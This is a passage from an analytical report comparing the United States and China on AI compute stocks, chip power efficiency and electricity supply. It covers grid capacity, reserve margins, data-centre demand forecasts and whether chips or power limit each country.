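| Epoch AI, customs data | October 2026 | Compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
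| Epoch AI, customs data | First half of 2026 | Newly acquired compute | 78% | Not given |

The latest cumulative shares come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and the figures for the end of 2025 and the first half of 2026 come from 何. China's 10 percent includes the chips it makes itself. The US share of new compute is higher than the US share of the total, so the US lead was still growing in early 2026. The 75 and 72 percent estimates use different data and definitions, so the apparent fall between them is not evidence against this growth.

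Epoch AI produced several of these numbers, so their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Compute Power by Geography*, a chart by Visuals for Humans, uses Epoch AI's cluster register and shows similar shares, 77.6 percent for the United States and 10.8 percent for China, but the register covers only a small part of the world's compute. The customs data are better evidence because they don't depend on whether anyone has publicly identified a cluster.

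ChinaTalk puts the world total at about 20 million H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's data on chip sales. If 75 percent of that was in the United States at the end of 2025, the American stock was about 15 million, eight times the amount in China. ChinaTalk says that China has access to about an eighth of the world's compute, but that figure includes rented chips. Without them, China's share is 9 percent, close to the customs estimate.

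Counting compute by owner gives different results. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Some of it is outside the United States, and Chinese companies rent part of it. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) notes that most leading AI developers don't own the chips they use. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 nearly equaled all the compute located in China.

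### Is total compute the right yardstick?

CSIS argues that compute should be the main measure of the technological competition. It projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a lead of about three to one. (The paper also gives a total of 4.8 million for China, but the components add up to 4.6 million.) The ratio understates the gap in arithmetic performance because 1.9 million of China's chips were H20s and similar models.

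China has about an eighth of the American compute, but its best models are only some months behind the American leaders. *US vs China* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which puts the performance gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7 percentage points, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 in early 2023.

A single model needs only a small part of a country's compute. Epoch AI calculates that a lab with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. CSIS accepts the point and concludes, somewhat at odds with its opening argument, that "national compute totals are not what matter". On this view, China only has to concentrate enough chips in one lab. CSIS thought China could already match the largest American clusters of the time, with about 100,000 chips, and scale up as they grew.

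The visible evidence so far is against China having concentrated its AI chips in one very large cluster. Horinger has about 7 percent of the compute of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, and the VNET site has about 11 percent. Epoch AI projects that the VNET site will triple to 388,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2027, still only a third of Colossus 2's current compute. Blablová and Rahman add that dozens of Chinese developers divide the country's chips among them. China may have a larger, unidentified site, and labs can train across several sites, but neither possibility is evidence of a concentrated cluster.

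If both countries can use better algorithms, their effective compute rises by the same factor and the ratio between them doesn't change. Better algorithms help the country with less compute only if its algorithms are better than its rival's, or if the goal is a fixed level of ability, which takes less compute to reach each year.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, favours the follower more directly, because the leader has already paid for the expensive part. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web. In November a US official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, a small gap in model quality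 partly reflects American compute and could widen again if American companies managed to block distillation.

RAND makes the better argument that total compute matters. It expected Chinese models to catch up during 2025 but thought this mattered less than how widely each country could use AI. Running models for millions of users and experimenting with new ones take a lot of compute, so a country with a small stock has to ration both. RAND compares AI systems to employees, and the United States could deploy about ten times as many as China.

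Revenue data give this argument some support. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much revenue from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, a gap similar in size to the one in compute. Lower prices in China and the free release of many Chinese models could explain part of the revenue gap, so the similarity doesn't show that compute is the cause.

A Chinese model that is released for free can also spread without Chinese chips. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that these models run on American chips and cloud services. National compute totals are therefore a better guide to who can provide AI services than to whose models people use.

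For running models, H100-equivalents may also be the wrong unit. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6 times, because newer systems have better memory and faster connections. The choice of unit matters particularly for China because of its H20s, which are worth about 1.8 million H100s by memory bandwidth, eight times as many as by arithmetic speed. That figure equals the whole stock of compute inside China by the usual measure.

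## Electricity supply: what the national statistics show

China uses more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and in 2025 it added about ten times as much generating capacity. The second figure is roughly correct as a count of new power stations but a poor guide to how much electricity a data centre can get. Commentators often cite it as evidence that China can power far more AI chips.

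### Capacity, consumption and yearly additions

Most of the figures come from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), China's National Energy Administration (NEA) and the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: capacity at end of period | about 3,350 GW | 3,890 GW | 4,160 GW (end of October) |
| China: capacity added | about 430 GW | about 540 GW | about 270 GW (ten months) |
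| China: net electricity demand | about 9,040 TWh | about 9,500 TWh | about 10,000 TWh (forecast) |
| US: capacity added | 48.6 GW | 53 GW | 86 GW (planned) |
| US: electricity consumption | about 4,110 TWh | 4,195 TWh | 4,248 TWh (forecast) |

American capacity is roughly 1,300 gigawatts, about a third of China's. The Chinese capacity totals are NEA figures, from Mysteel's *China's installed solar power capacity up 35.4% to 1.20 billion kilowatts* (2026) and 新华网's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026). The Chinese demand figures come from IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, and the 2026 demand forecast applies the 5.5 percent growth expected in IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026). The American consumption figures for 2025 and 2026 are EIA's, reported in Energy Connects' *Record US power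 demand brings AI-energy nexus into sharp focus* (2026).

Generation is slightly higher than consumption in both countries because power stations use some electricity and power lines lose some. Chinese statistics usually count these losses as consumption, which probably explains why S&P Global puts China's 2025 consumption above 10,000 terawatt-hours while the IEA's net figure is about 9,500.

Widely repeated figures for capacity additions are 429 gigawatts in China and 51 in the United States for 2024, and about 540 and 60 for 2025. The Chinese figure for 2025 matches the NEA totals, and the one for 2024 is plausible. China added over 430 gigawatts of wind and solar in 2025, 22 percent more than the year before, according to the Chinese government's website, gov.cn (2026). That implies about 355 gigawatts of wind and solar in 2024, leaving about 75 of the 429 gigawatts for coal, gas, hydro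 and nuclear.

Both American figures are too high. Renewables Now reports that EIA counted 48.6 gigawatts for 2024, and EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) gives 53 gigawatts for 2025. The figure of 60 may include rooftop solar. EIA counts only utility-scale plants, and PV Magazine (2026) reports that Americans install more than 6 gigawatts of small-scale solar a year. Or the figure may come from developers' plans, which were 63 gigawatts at the start of 2025 and 64 in August, according to EIA's *U.S. developers report half of new electric generating capacity* (2025).

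With these corrections, China added about 9 times as much capacity as the United States in 2024 and 10 times as much in 2025. But the two countries count different things. The American total for 2025 includes 15 gigawatts of batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it, while the Chinese total appears to exclude batteries and includes rooftop solar. Without batteries and with rooftop solar, the American total is about 44 gigawatts, and the ratio rises to 12. The Chinese figures are also differences between year-end totals, so plant closures reduce them, while EIA counts new plants without subtracting closed ones.

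The gap is likely to narrow in 2026. If American developers complete the same share of their plans as in 2025, they will add about 72 gigawatts. China's solar installations have slowed sharply, to about 130 gigawatts in the first ten months, compared with 314 in all of 2025. The China Electricity Council, an industry body, expected more than 400 gigawatts of new capacity of all kinds in 2026, according to Webull's *Electricity consumption is expected to increase by 5%-6% year-on-year in 2026*. To meet that forecast, Chinese developers would have to add another 130 gigawatts in November and December.

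### From capacity to energy

Wind and solar made up 47.3 percent of China's capacity at the end of 2025 but produced only 22 percent of its electricity that year. Engineers describe this difference with the *capacity factor*, a plant's output over a year divided by what it would produce at full power all year. The table uses rounded factors typical of recent years.

| Source | Capacity factor, China | Capacity factor, US | Yearly output of 1 GW, China | Yearly output of 1 GW, US |
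|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 13% | 24% | 1.1 TWh | 2.1 TWh |
| Wind | 23% | 34% | 2.0 TWh | 3.0 TWh |
| Gas | 30% | 60% | 2.6 TWh | 5.3 TWh |
| Coal | 50% | 45% | 4.4 TWh | 3.9 TWh |
| Nuclear | 90% | 92% | 7.9 TWh | 8.1 TWh |

Weather limits wind and solar output, but a coal or gas plant has a low capacity factor mostly because its operator chooses not to run it, and it could produce more if needed. The American gas figure is for efficient combined-cycle plants. The Chinese factors for wind and solar may be slightly too high. Together they imply an average of 16.6 percent for 2025, but if wind and solar produced 22 percent of 10,000 terawatt-hours, the average was 15.5 percent.

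China needs about 7 gigawatts of solar to match the yearly output of 1 gigawatt of nuclear. Its nuclear capacity grew by 24 gigawatts between 2016 and 2024, according to EIA's *China’s nuclear power capacity nearly doubled since 2016* (2026). The added reactors produce about half as much electricity as the solar panels China installed in 2025.

The same factors convert the 2025 additions into average output. China's 314 gigawatts of new solar will produce about 41 gigawatts on average. According to gmt8press' *By the end of 2025, the total installed power generation capacity* (2026), China's wind capacity grew by 22.9 percent. That is about 119 gigawatts, which will produce about 27 on average. The other 107 gigawatts, mostly coal and gas, would produce about 53 at a capacity factor of 50 percent. The total average output is about 120 gigawatts, less than a quarter of the capacity added.

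In the United States, about 27 of the 53 gigawatts were solar, 15 were batteries, and 11 were mostly wind and gas. Together they will produce an average of 10 to 13 gigawatts. The ratio between the countries in average output is therefore still about ten to one, because American solar panels and wind turbines produce more per gigawatt of capacity than Chinese ones, which roughly offsets the fact that batteries generate no electricity.

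The picture changes more when these additions are set against growth in demand:

| 2025 | Yearly output of new plants | Growth in demand | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, all sources | about 1,070 TWh | about 460 TWh | 2.3 |
| China, wind and solar only | about 600 TWh | about 460 TWh | 1.3 |
| United States, all sources | 90 to 115 TWh | about 85 TWh | 1.0 to 1.3 |

China builds far more new electricity supply than the United States because its demand is growing by far more. Relative to demand growth, China adds about twice as much supply. This lead nearly disappears if China's new coal plants mainly replace output from older plants or serve as backup for evenings without wind or sun. The US ratio of new supply to demand growth would be lower if it accounted for plant closures.

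China's experience in 2025 fits this estimate. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* reports that coal use in the power sector fell because demand grew more slowly and renewables expanded quickly. The margin has since shrunk. The IEA expects Chinese demand to grow by 520 terawatt-hours in 2026, while wind and solar plants added in the year to October 2026 would produce about 450 terawatt-hours a year.

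That forecast now looks high. Chinese plants ran for an average of 2,406 hours between January and October, 214 fewer than a year earlier, according to 每日经济新闻's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026). Capacity was 10.9 percent higher and hours were 8.2 percent lower, so output grew by only about 2 percent. China's statistics bureau reported 1.8 percent growth for larger producers, according to 第一财经's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026). Neither number covers the smallest plants, but even if every solar panel added over the past year were on a rooftop and missing from the count, total growth would be only about 4 percent.

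The fall in running hours also suggests that China has more unused capacity than a year ago. A growing share of solar and wind lowers the average by itself, but using the factors above, this explains less than half of the fall. The rest came from existing plants running less.

### Reserve margins

A grid needs enough power at the moment of highest demand, whatever the yearly totals. Planners measure this with the *reserve margin*:

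reserve margin = (available capacity − peak demand) ÷ peak demand

PJM runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states and the District of Columbia. It is a useful example because it includes Virginia, a hub for data centres. In its winter outlook, PJM (2026) expects 182.4 gigawatts of operational capacity and a record winter peak demand of about 147.5 gigawatts, which gives a reserve margin of 24 percent. The margin falls to 21 percent if demand includes the roughly 3.2 gigawatts PJM expects to export to its neighbours.

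About 32 gigawatts would then be left over, but most of that is not available to new customers because generators break down, gas supplies can fail in cold weather, and a severe winter can push demand above the forecast. If PJM kept a 20 percent reserve, it could add less than 2 gigawatts of new load at the winter peak, though it could serve much more at other times, when demand is lower.

"Spare capacity" can mean very different things. On average, about two-thirds of China's generating capacity, or nearly 2,800 gigawatts, was idle in the first ten months of 2026. Much of that was solar panels at night. Only capacity that is available at peak demand, beyond the required reserve, can supply a data centre around the clock.

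### Will China have 400 gigawatts to spare?

A widely repeated claim, usually credited to Goldman Sachs, is that China will have about 400 gigawatts of spare capacity by 2030. Running at full power all year, that capacity would generate 3,500 terawatt-hours, more than a third of China's current demand.

A rough model can test whether the number is plausible. China had about 2,120 gigawatts of capacity other than wind and solar in October 2026 and had added about 105 over the previous year. At that pace it will have about 2,510 by the summer of 2030. Wind and solar would grow from 2,040 to about 3,180. China's peak demand was about 1,500 gigawatts in 2025, and if it grows at the 4.9 percent a year that the IEA forecasts for total demand, it will reach about 1,905 in 2030.

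The result depends on how much of this capacity is available at the peak. The first row below assumes that 80 percent of coal, gas, hydro and nuclear capacity is available, and 10 percent of wind and solar capacity.

| Assumptions for 2030 | Capacity above peak demand |
|---|---|
| Starting case | about 425 GW |
| Wind and solar 5% available | about 265 GW |
| Other plants 75% available | about 300 GW |
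| Peak demand grows 6% a year | about 320 GW |
| All three changes together | about 40 GW |

A figure of 400 gigawatts is possible, but modest changes to the assumptions would remove most of it. Reaching that figure also requires China to keep building coal and gas plants at roughly the present rate. The model omits batteries, which would help with short evening peaks.

The starting case does not subtract a reserve either. A reserve equal to 15 percent of peak demand would take about 285 gigawatts and leave about 140. If the published figure of 400 gigawatts counts the normal reserve as spare capacity, it greatly overstates the power available to new users. Even 140 gigawatts would be several times what China's data centres are likely to need by 2030. But the weakest case leaves far less than a normal reserve, so the surplus depends on continued construction.

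### The latest US reliability assessments

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability in the United States and much of Canada, publishes a ten-year assessment every year. The latest, the *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, was published on 29 January 2026 and rates 13 of NERC's 23 areas as being at elevated or high risk of electricity shortfalls within five years, according to POWER Magazine. An area is at high risk if it misses its regulator's reserve target or exceeds NERC's limits on expected shortfalls, which generally correspond to one day of lost supply in ten years. An area is at elevated risk if shortages are likely only in more extreme conditions.

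Utility Dive lists PJM, Texas, the central grid operated by MISO and parts of the Pacific Northwest among the high-risk areas. NERC expects peak summer demand to rise by 224 gigawatts, or 24 percent, in ten years, mostly because of new data centres. Its ten-year forecast a year earlier was about 40 percent lower.

The short-term outlook is better. *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn't Settled the Capacity Question* (Larson, 2026) reports that NERC found no high-risk areas for the summer of 2026, though analysts expect the pressure to return by 2030. NERC's winter assessment, published in November, also found more resources available. *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements* (Walton, 2026) reports that the main remaining problems are gas pipelines and transmission lines in parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England.

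The consultancy Grid Strategies considers NERC's ten-year assessment too pessimistic. It argues that more transmission between regions would remove many of the shortfalls, and that data centres may need much less power than NERC assumes. It thinks that with these and other corrections, every region could meet its peak summer demand and reserve needs in 2030. Some newer evidence supports this view. According to a headline in Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability*, MISO's outlook has improved because planned generation is growing faster than demand. But Grid Strategies' best case depends on several conditions being met together, including "rapid action" on the grid.

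Data centres also create a risk that reserve margins do not measure. When voltage dips, many can switch to backup power at once, suddenly leaving the grid with too much generation. In November, NERC and PJM sent the federal energy regulator separate proposals on reliability requirements for large computing loads (Patel 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

### How much power data centres will need

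American data centres used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the country's electricity, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). Chinese data centres used about 100 TWh, judging by the growth rates in *Energy demand from AI* (International Energy Agency, 2025). The agency expected data-centre consumption to grow by about 240 TWh in the United States and 175 TWh in China between 2024 and 2030.

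The two increases are similar in size but affect the grids very differently. China expects its total electricity demand to grow by about 2,600 terawatt-hours between 2025 and 2030, and data centres account for well under a tenth of that growth. The wind and solar plants it added in 2025 alone will produce more than three times the extra electricity its data centres need. In the United States, data centres made up around half of demand growth in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*, and the IEA expects about the same share through 2030. American utilities were used to nearly flat demand, while Chinese utilities have been expanding quickly for decades.

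Forecasts for the United States differ widely:

| Forecast | US data centres in 2030 |
|---|---|
| IEA, April 2025 | about 430 TWh |
| Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), 2026 | 390 to 800 TWh |
| Smith and colleagues, June 2026 | 649 TWh (range 521 to 843) |

The IEA and Berkeley Lab use similar methods, multiplying the number of servers in use by the power each draws, then adding cooling and other overheads. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference between the two estimates mainly to assumptions about future shipments of servers and AI chips. Shipment data are poor because they depend on assumed chip prices and because companies that design their own chips rarely say how many they install. In the newest industry data, forecast shipments for 2030 are lower than before by as much as half, while forecast revenue is higher.

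How heavily the chips are used affects estimated consumption even more. The Berkeley Lab model assumes that servers running finished AI models are 20 percent utilised in 2030 and draw 20 percent of their rated power when idle. Raising both figures to 30 percent increases total consumption by 21 percent, to 782 terawatt-hours, with no additional servers. By comparison, installing 15 percent fewer AI chips lowers the total by 11 percent, and retiring them after four years instead of five lowers it by 9 percent.

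In April 2026 the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* kept its central forecast for the world's data centre electricity use in 2030 at about 950 terawatt-hours, up from 485 in 2025. This is hard to reconcile with Berkeley Lab's central estimate of 649 terawatt-hours for the United States. If China used about 275, only about 25 would be left for the rest of the world, far less than it uses now. Either American demand will be well below that estimate or the IEA's world total is too low.

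Percentages can also cause confusion because they depend on the forecast used for the national total. Berkeley Lab says data centres will use 11.8 percent of American electricity in 2030, but it takes the total from NERC, whose forecast implies about 5,500 terawatt-hours. The IEA's growth forecast implies about 4,600 terawatt-hours, which would raise the same data centres' share to 14 percent. EPRI's range of 9 to 17 percent, reported by Energy Central, also depends on the total used.

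A gigawatt figure can refer to average use or to the size of a grid connection. The forecast consumption of 649 terawatt-hours a year averages 74 gigawatts. Berkeley Lab estimates that data centres would need 148 gigawatts of connections to use that much electricity, because they draw only about half of their contracted maximum. Treating the 148 gigawatts as continuous demand would double the forecast.

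### Connection queues and equipment delays

New data centres are concentrated in a few American states. S&P Global (2026) forecast that data centres' grid demand would grow by 36 percent this year in Texas, to 13.5 gigawatts, and more than double in Indiana, to 1.6 gigawatts. A national surplus is of little use to a data centre in Texas if the local grid cannot deliver the power.

Before a large customer connects, the grid operator studies whether the network can carry the load and what upgrades it needs. In a report on energy and AI, IEA (2026) says the wait for a connection can be five to ten years in many places, whereas developers can build a data centre in one or two. The queue for large loads in Texas grew from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to over 230 gigawatts in January 2026, compared with the state's record demand of 85 gigawatts.

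Most of those projects will never be built, so the queue is a poor forecast of demand. Data centres made up about three-quarters of the Texas queue in late 2024. If that share has not changed, Texas alone has about 170 gigawatts of data-centre applications, more connection capacity than Berkeley Lab expects data centres to need nationwide in 2030. The queue is still an obstacle, because engineers have to study speculative projects alongside serious ones.

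Power equipment is also scarce. The IEA puts delivery times at two to three years for transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, and around five years for gas turbines. American buyers ordered about 54 gigawatts of gas turbines in 2025, a little over 40 percent of the world total. Worldwide orders were therefore about 130 gigawatts, more than twice the 50 to 60 gigawatts that the leading manufacturers can make in a year.

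Data centres are only partly responsible for the turbine queue. Buyers intended about a tenth of the American turbines to power data centres directly. Another 24 gigawatts went to states where data-centre demand is high or growing fast, but utilities there also have other new customers. The IEA describes a "scarcity mentality" in which companies order early because they expect longer waits, which lengthens the queue.

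### On-site generation and flexible demand

A third of planned American data centres would avoid the grid by using their own power plants, according to the research firm Cleanview, cited in E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. The IEA counts over 100 gigawatts of planned gas plants for data centres worldwide, of which only about 13 gigawatts are outside the United States.

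The IEA examined satellite images of sites with 50 gigawatts of planned capacity. In February 2026, three-quarters of that capacity had no visible construction, and only about 5 percent was complete or nearly so, the same as a year earlier. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas capacity to power data centres by 2030.

A plant also needs more capacity than the data centre it supplies. Gas turbines are available 85 to 95 percent of the time, so at a site with ten of them, one is likely to be out of service fairly often. The IEA calculates that a 1-gigawatt data centre needs 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of turbines to match the reliability of the grid. The expected 15 to 27 gigawatts of capacity could therefore serve about 9 to 21 gigawatts of demand. By comparison, average American data-centre demand grows by 52 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030 in Berkeley Lab's central case.

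The extra turbines make on-site power expensive. With turbines at the lower end of that reliability range, it would cost about $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour, while large industrial customers in Texas and Louisiana pay as little as $60. Developers may accept the higher price if it gets valuable chips running sooner, but the wait for turbines is five years, so on-site power may not be faster than a grid connection.

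AI workloads are also hard to power because their demand can change faster than generators can respond. In one case, the power drawn by a block of training servers rose from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second, whereas a typical small turbine needs about five minutes to start and reach full output. Operators use batteries and other storage to cover the shortfall.

A cheaper option is to use the existing grid more fully. Demand peaks in only a small number of hours a year, so a data centre that agrees to cut its use during those hours can connect with less new generation. Data centre operators can move some work to another time or site, or run on batteries and backup generators. The IEA recommends offering faster connections to customers who accept such limits. *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* (Skinner, 2026) reports that grid operators can also seek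 emergency powers to order data centres to run on their own generators as a last resort this winter.

Data centres would also need less grid capacity if they used more of their existing connections. EPRI found that the largest data centres used an average of 75 percent of their grid connection, and smaller shared ones used 57 percent. If all American data centres reached 75 percent, Berkeley Lab's figure of 148 gigawatts of connections would fall to about 99 gigawatts for the same consumption. But some of the unused capacity is kept for safety, and new data centres take time to fill with servers.

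### Western power and eastern users in China

China's main difficulty is that much of its wind, solar and coal power is in the north and west, far from most of its people and businesses in the east. It can send the electricity east or build data centers near the power plants.

China has built 46 ultra-high-voltage lines, which lose relatively little power over long distances. S&P Global reports that four opened in 2025 and that total transmission capacity between provinces reached 370 gigawatts. If the 46 lines account for nearly all of that capacity, they average about 8 gigawatts each. The IEA's forecast for Chinese data centres implies about 20 gigawatts of additional average demand by 2030, which three such lines could supply. Data centres must share the lines with all other users in the east, but their additional demand is small compared with the capacity China already builds.

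China's "East Data, West Compute" programme aims to move computing west, and the country is upgrading its fibre-optic network to support it. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres through optical fibre. That delay is too long for some financial trading but hardly noticeable to someone waiting seconds for an AI model's answer, and training does not need to be near users at all. Companies are already building where power is plentiful, for example at Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia.

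Cheap power has not guaranteed that China's data centres are useful. The IEA reports that Chinese officials, including the president, have warned against overinvestment and that developers have recently cancelled many projects.

Solar panels dominate the capacity figures, but they will not be the main source of electricity for the new data centres. The IEA expects coal to supply about a fifth of the world's data-centre electricity in 2030, or about 200 terawatt-hours, primarily in China. If China generates nearly all of that, coal would provide around 70 percent of the electricity used by its data centres.

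## Chips and electricity together: which one limits each country

An AI chip adds to a country's compute only once it has power, and spare power adds nothing until there is a chip to use it. A simple formula joins the two:

fielded compute = compute per chip × the smaller of (chips available) and (power available ÷ (system power per chip × building overhead))

*System power per chip* is the power a whole server or rack uses divided by its number of AI chips, so it includes the ordinary processors, internal networking and fans. *Building overhead*, also called power usage effectiveness (PUE), is a ratio that accounts for cooling and electrical losses. An overhead of 1.2 means the site draws 20 percent more power than its computing equipment uses.

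### Performance per watt

Huawei and Nvidia each sell a server that has eight AI chips and consumes 14.5 kilowatts. Huawei rates its Atlas 650E, which uses Ascend 950DT chips, at 12.48 petaflops of 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia rates its DGX B300 at 108 petaflops, about 8.7 times as much for the same power.

Large installations mostly use racks. The table's figures for the Atlas 950 cabinet come from Huawei's specifications, and the DGX B300's power comes from Nvidia's documentation. The 142 kilowatts for a GB300 rack is the maximum in a power and cooling design described in ITWeb's *Vertiv develops energy-efficient cooling, power reference architecture for NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 platform* (2025). The rack's performance figure comes from Nvidia. The 227 kilowatts for a Vera Rubin rack is the highest power setting in Nvidia's planning guide.

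| System | AI chips | System power, kW | Power per chip, kW | 4-bit petaflops per kW | Memory bandwidth per kW, TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 650E server | 8 Ascend 950DT | 14.5 | 1.8 | 0.86 | 2.2 |
| Atlas 950 cabinet | 64 Ascend 950DT | about 100 | 1.6 | 1.14 | 2.6 |
| DGX B300 server | 8 B300 | 14.5 | 1.8 | 7.4 | 4.4 |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 72 B300 | 142 | 2.0 | 7.6 | 4.1 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 72 Rubin | 227 | 3.2 | 11.1 | 7.0 |

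Nvidia's GB300 rack does 6.7 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per watt as Huawei's cabinet. The ratio is about 3.9 for 8-bit arithmetic and only 1.6 for memory bandwidth. The 8-bit ratio is close to Bernstein's estimate, reported in Yicai Global's *China's AI Capex to Reach USD547 Billion by 2030*, that leading Chinese chips are about a quarter as power-efficient as leading American ones.

The efficiency gap was smaller a generation ago. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* lists 559 kilowatts for Huawei's 384-chip system and 145 for Nvidia's GB200 rack, and finds that Huawei's used 2.3 times as much power per 16-bit operation. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, put the difference at 2.6 times. Nvidia's efficiency has since improved, while Huawei's at 16 bits has fallen from 0.54 petaflops per kilowatt in the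 384-chip system to 0.31 in the Atlas 950 cabinet. Huawei built the 950 for lower precision, and at 8 bits it reaches 0.59, so a customer who can use 8-bit numbers loses no efficiency by moving to the newer chip.

The Atlas 950 figures are probably too favorable to Huawei. Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* says the full system has 32 communication cabinets as well as 128 compute cabinets. If each communication cabinet used as much power as a compute cabinet, which is likely an overestimate, the full system would use 1.95 kilowatts per chip. The chips also run 11 percent below their headline speed of 2 petaflops in the cabinet and 22 percent below it in the air-cooled server.

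Vendors' efficiency claims need the same care. Nvidia says Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell, as Epoch AI reports, but the table shows an improvement of only about 1.5 times in arithmetic performance. *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide from the server maker 2CRSi, lists 3.6 exaflops for a Rubin rack running finished models, or 50 petaflops per chip. Replacing the 35 petaflops assumed here with that figure raises the improvement to only about 2.1 times. The rest of the claimed gain would have to come from faster memory, better software or a favourable choice of workload.

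### The power needed for 2026 output

Huawei's two HBM-based chips use about 1.5 kilowatts each at system level, 1.46 for the 910C and 1.56 for the 950DT. Applying 1.5 to the 950PR as well is an assumption, since that chip has different memory. With 2 kilowatts for an average Nvidia chip and an overhead of 20 percent for both companies, Epoch AI's production estimates give:

| 2026 output | Huawei | Nvidia |
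|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Power needed | 2.7 GW | 14.2 GW |
| Compute, H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Compute per gigawatt | about 330,000 | about 1.6 million |

A gigawatt of Nvidia chips therefore provides about five times as much compute as a gigawatt of Ascends. The Ascend average includes 430,000 910C chips, which raise it. A gigawatt of 950s alone would provide about 270,000 H100-equivalents.

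Nvidia's total power requirement could be slightly higher because Rubin chips use more power. If Nvidia made only B300s and Rubins, its estimated compute output would imply that about 9 percent of its chips were Rubins, and the power needed would rise to 14.7 gigawatts. These are maximum figures, and chips in normal use draw less.

### What more power would add

The formula behaves very differently depending on whether chips or power is short. If each company's customers had 10 gigawatts for its 2026 chips, Ascend users would run out of chips first, and Nvidia users would run out of power first.

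| Change | Ascends: compute, H100-equivalents | Nvidia chips: compute, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case, 10 GW | 0.88 million | 16.2 million |
| Twice the power | 0.88 million | 23 million |
| Twice the chips | 1.76 million | 16.2 million |
| Same chips at half the power | 0.88 million | 23 million |

Extra power wouldn't increase the Ascend users' compute, because they already have more than three times the power they need. Better efficiency would only lower their electricity bill. Twice as many chips would double their compute and use only 5.4 of the 10 gigawatts.

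Cheap, plentiful power makes weaker chips more practical to use. Matching the 4-bit arithmetic speed of one B300 takes 6.75 Ascend 950DTs, which use about 10.5 kilowatts, compared with 2 for the B300. At $60 per megawatt-hour, which some large industrial customers in Texas pay, the extra electricity costs about $5,400 a year, or $27,000 over five years. The chips themselves add more, about $95,000, at Epoch AI's assumed prices of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. A Chinese company that can't buy the B300 will accept both costs.

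Running 23 million H100-equivalents on the 2026 mix of Ascend chips would take about 70 gigawatts. For China, adding that much power would be a large construction programme, but within the range of what it builds every year. A country with little spare power would find the same chips much harder to power.

### China is short of chips

Huawei's 2026 output would need 2.7 gigawatts, and running those chips at full power all year would use about 24 terawatt-hours, a quarter of one percent of China's electricity demand. In the starting case of the rough model of China's grid for 2030, about 140 gigawatts remain after peak demand and a normal reserve. That could power 78 million Ascends, more than 50 times Huawei's 2026 output. The surplus is fragile, but China could lose nearly all of it and still have enough power for the chips it can make now.

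Bernstein's report of 7 December 2026 also names domestic chip supply as the main bottleneck for China's AI expansion, ahead of power and funding. According to Yicai Global's summary, the report suggests that China's strengths in energy could narrow the gap in computing capacity "through larger-scale infrastructure deployment". Larger-scale deployment requires more chips, so this is possible only if chip supply grows too.

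Some Chinese data centres have power and equipment but too little useful work. The Daily Star's *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings* cites a Reuters report of utilisation as low as 20 percent. It also quotes a forecast by Bernstein's Qingyuan Lin that by 2028 China will have a surplus of the less powerful chips used to run models, even though chips for training are scarce. The formula adds all chips together, so it does not show that a country can have too few good chips and too many poor ones. The formula also measures the compute a country can run, which may be much more than it uses.

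### The American dispute

The United States is much closer to the point where both inputs run short. According to Epoch AI's customs data, 78 percent of the world's new compute went to the United States in the first half of 2026. If that share of Nvidia's chips went there, they would need about 11 gigawatts at full power, and chips from Google, Amazon and others would need several more. The power plants that American developers completed in 2025 will produce 10 to 13 gigawatts on average. A small change in either supply could therefore decide which one is the limit, which may explain why industry leaders have named different limits at different times.

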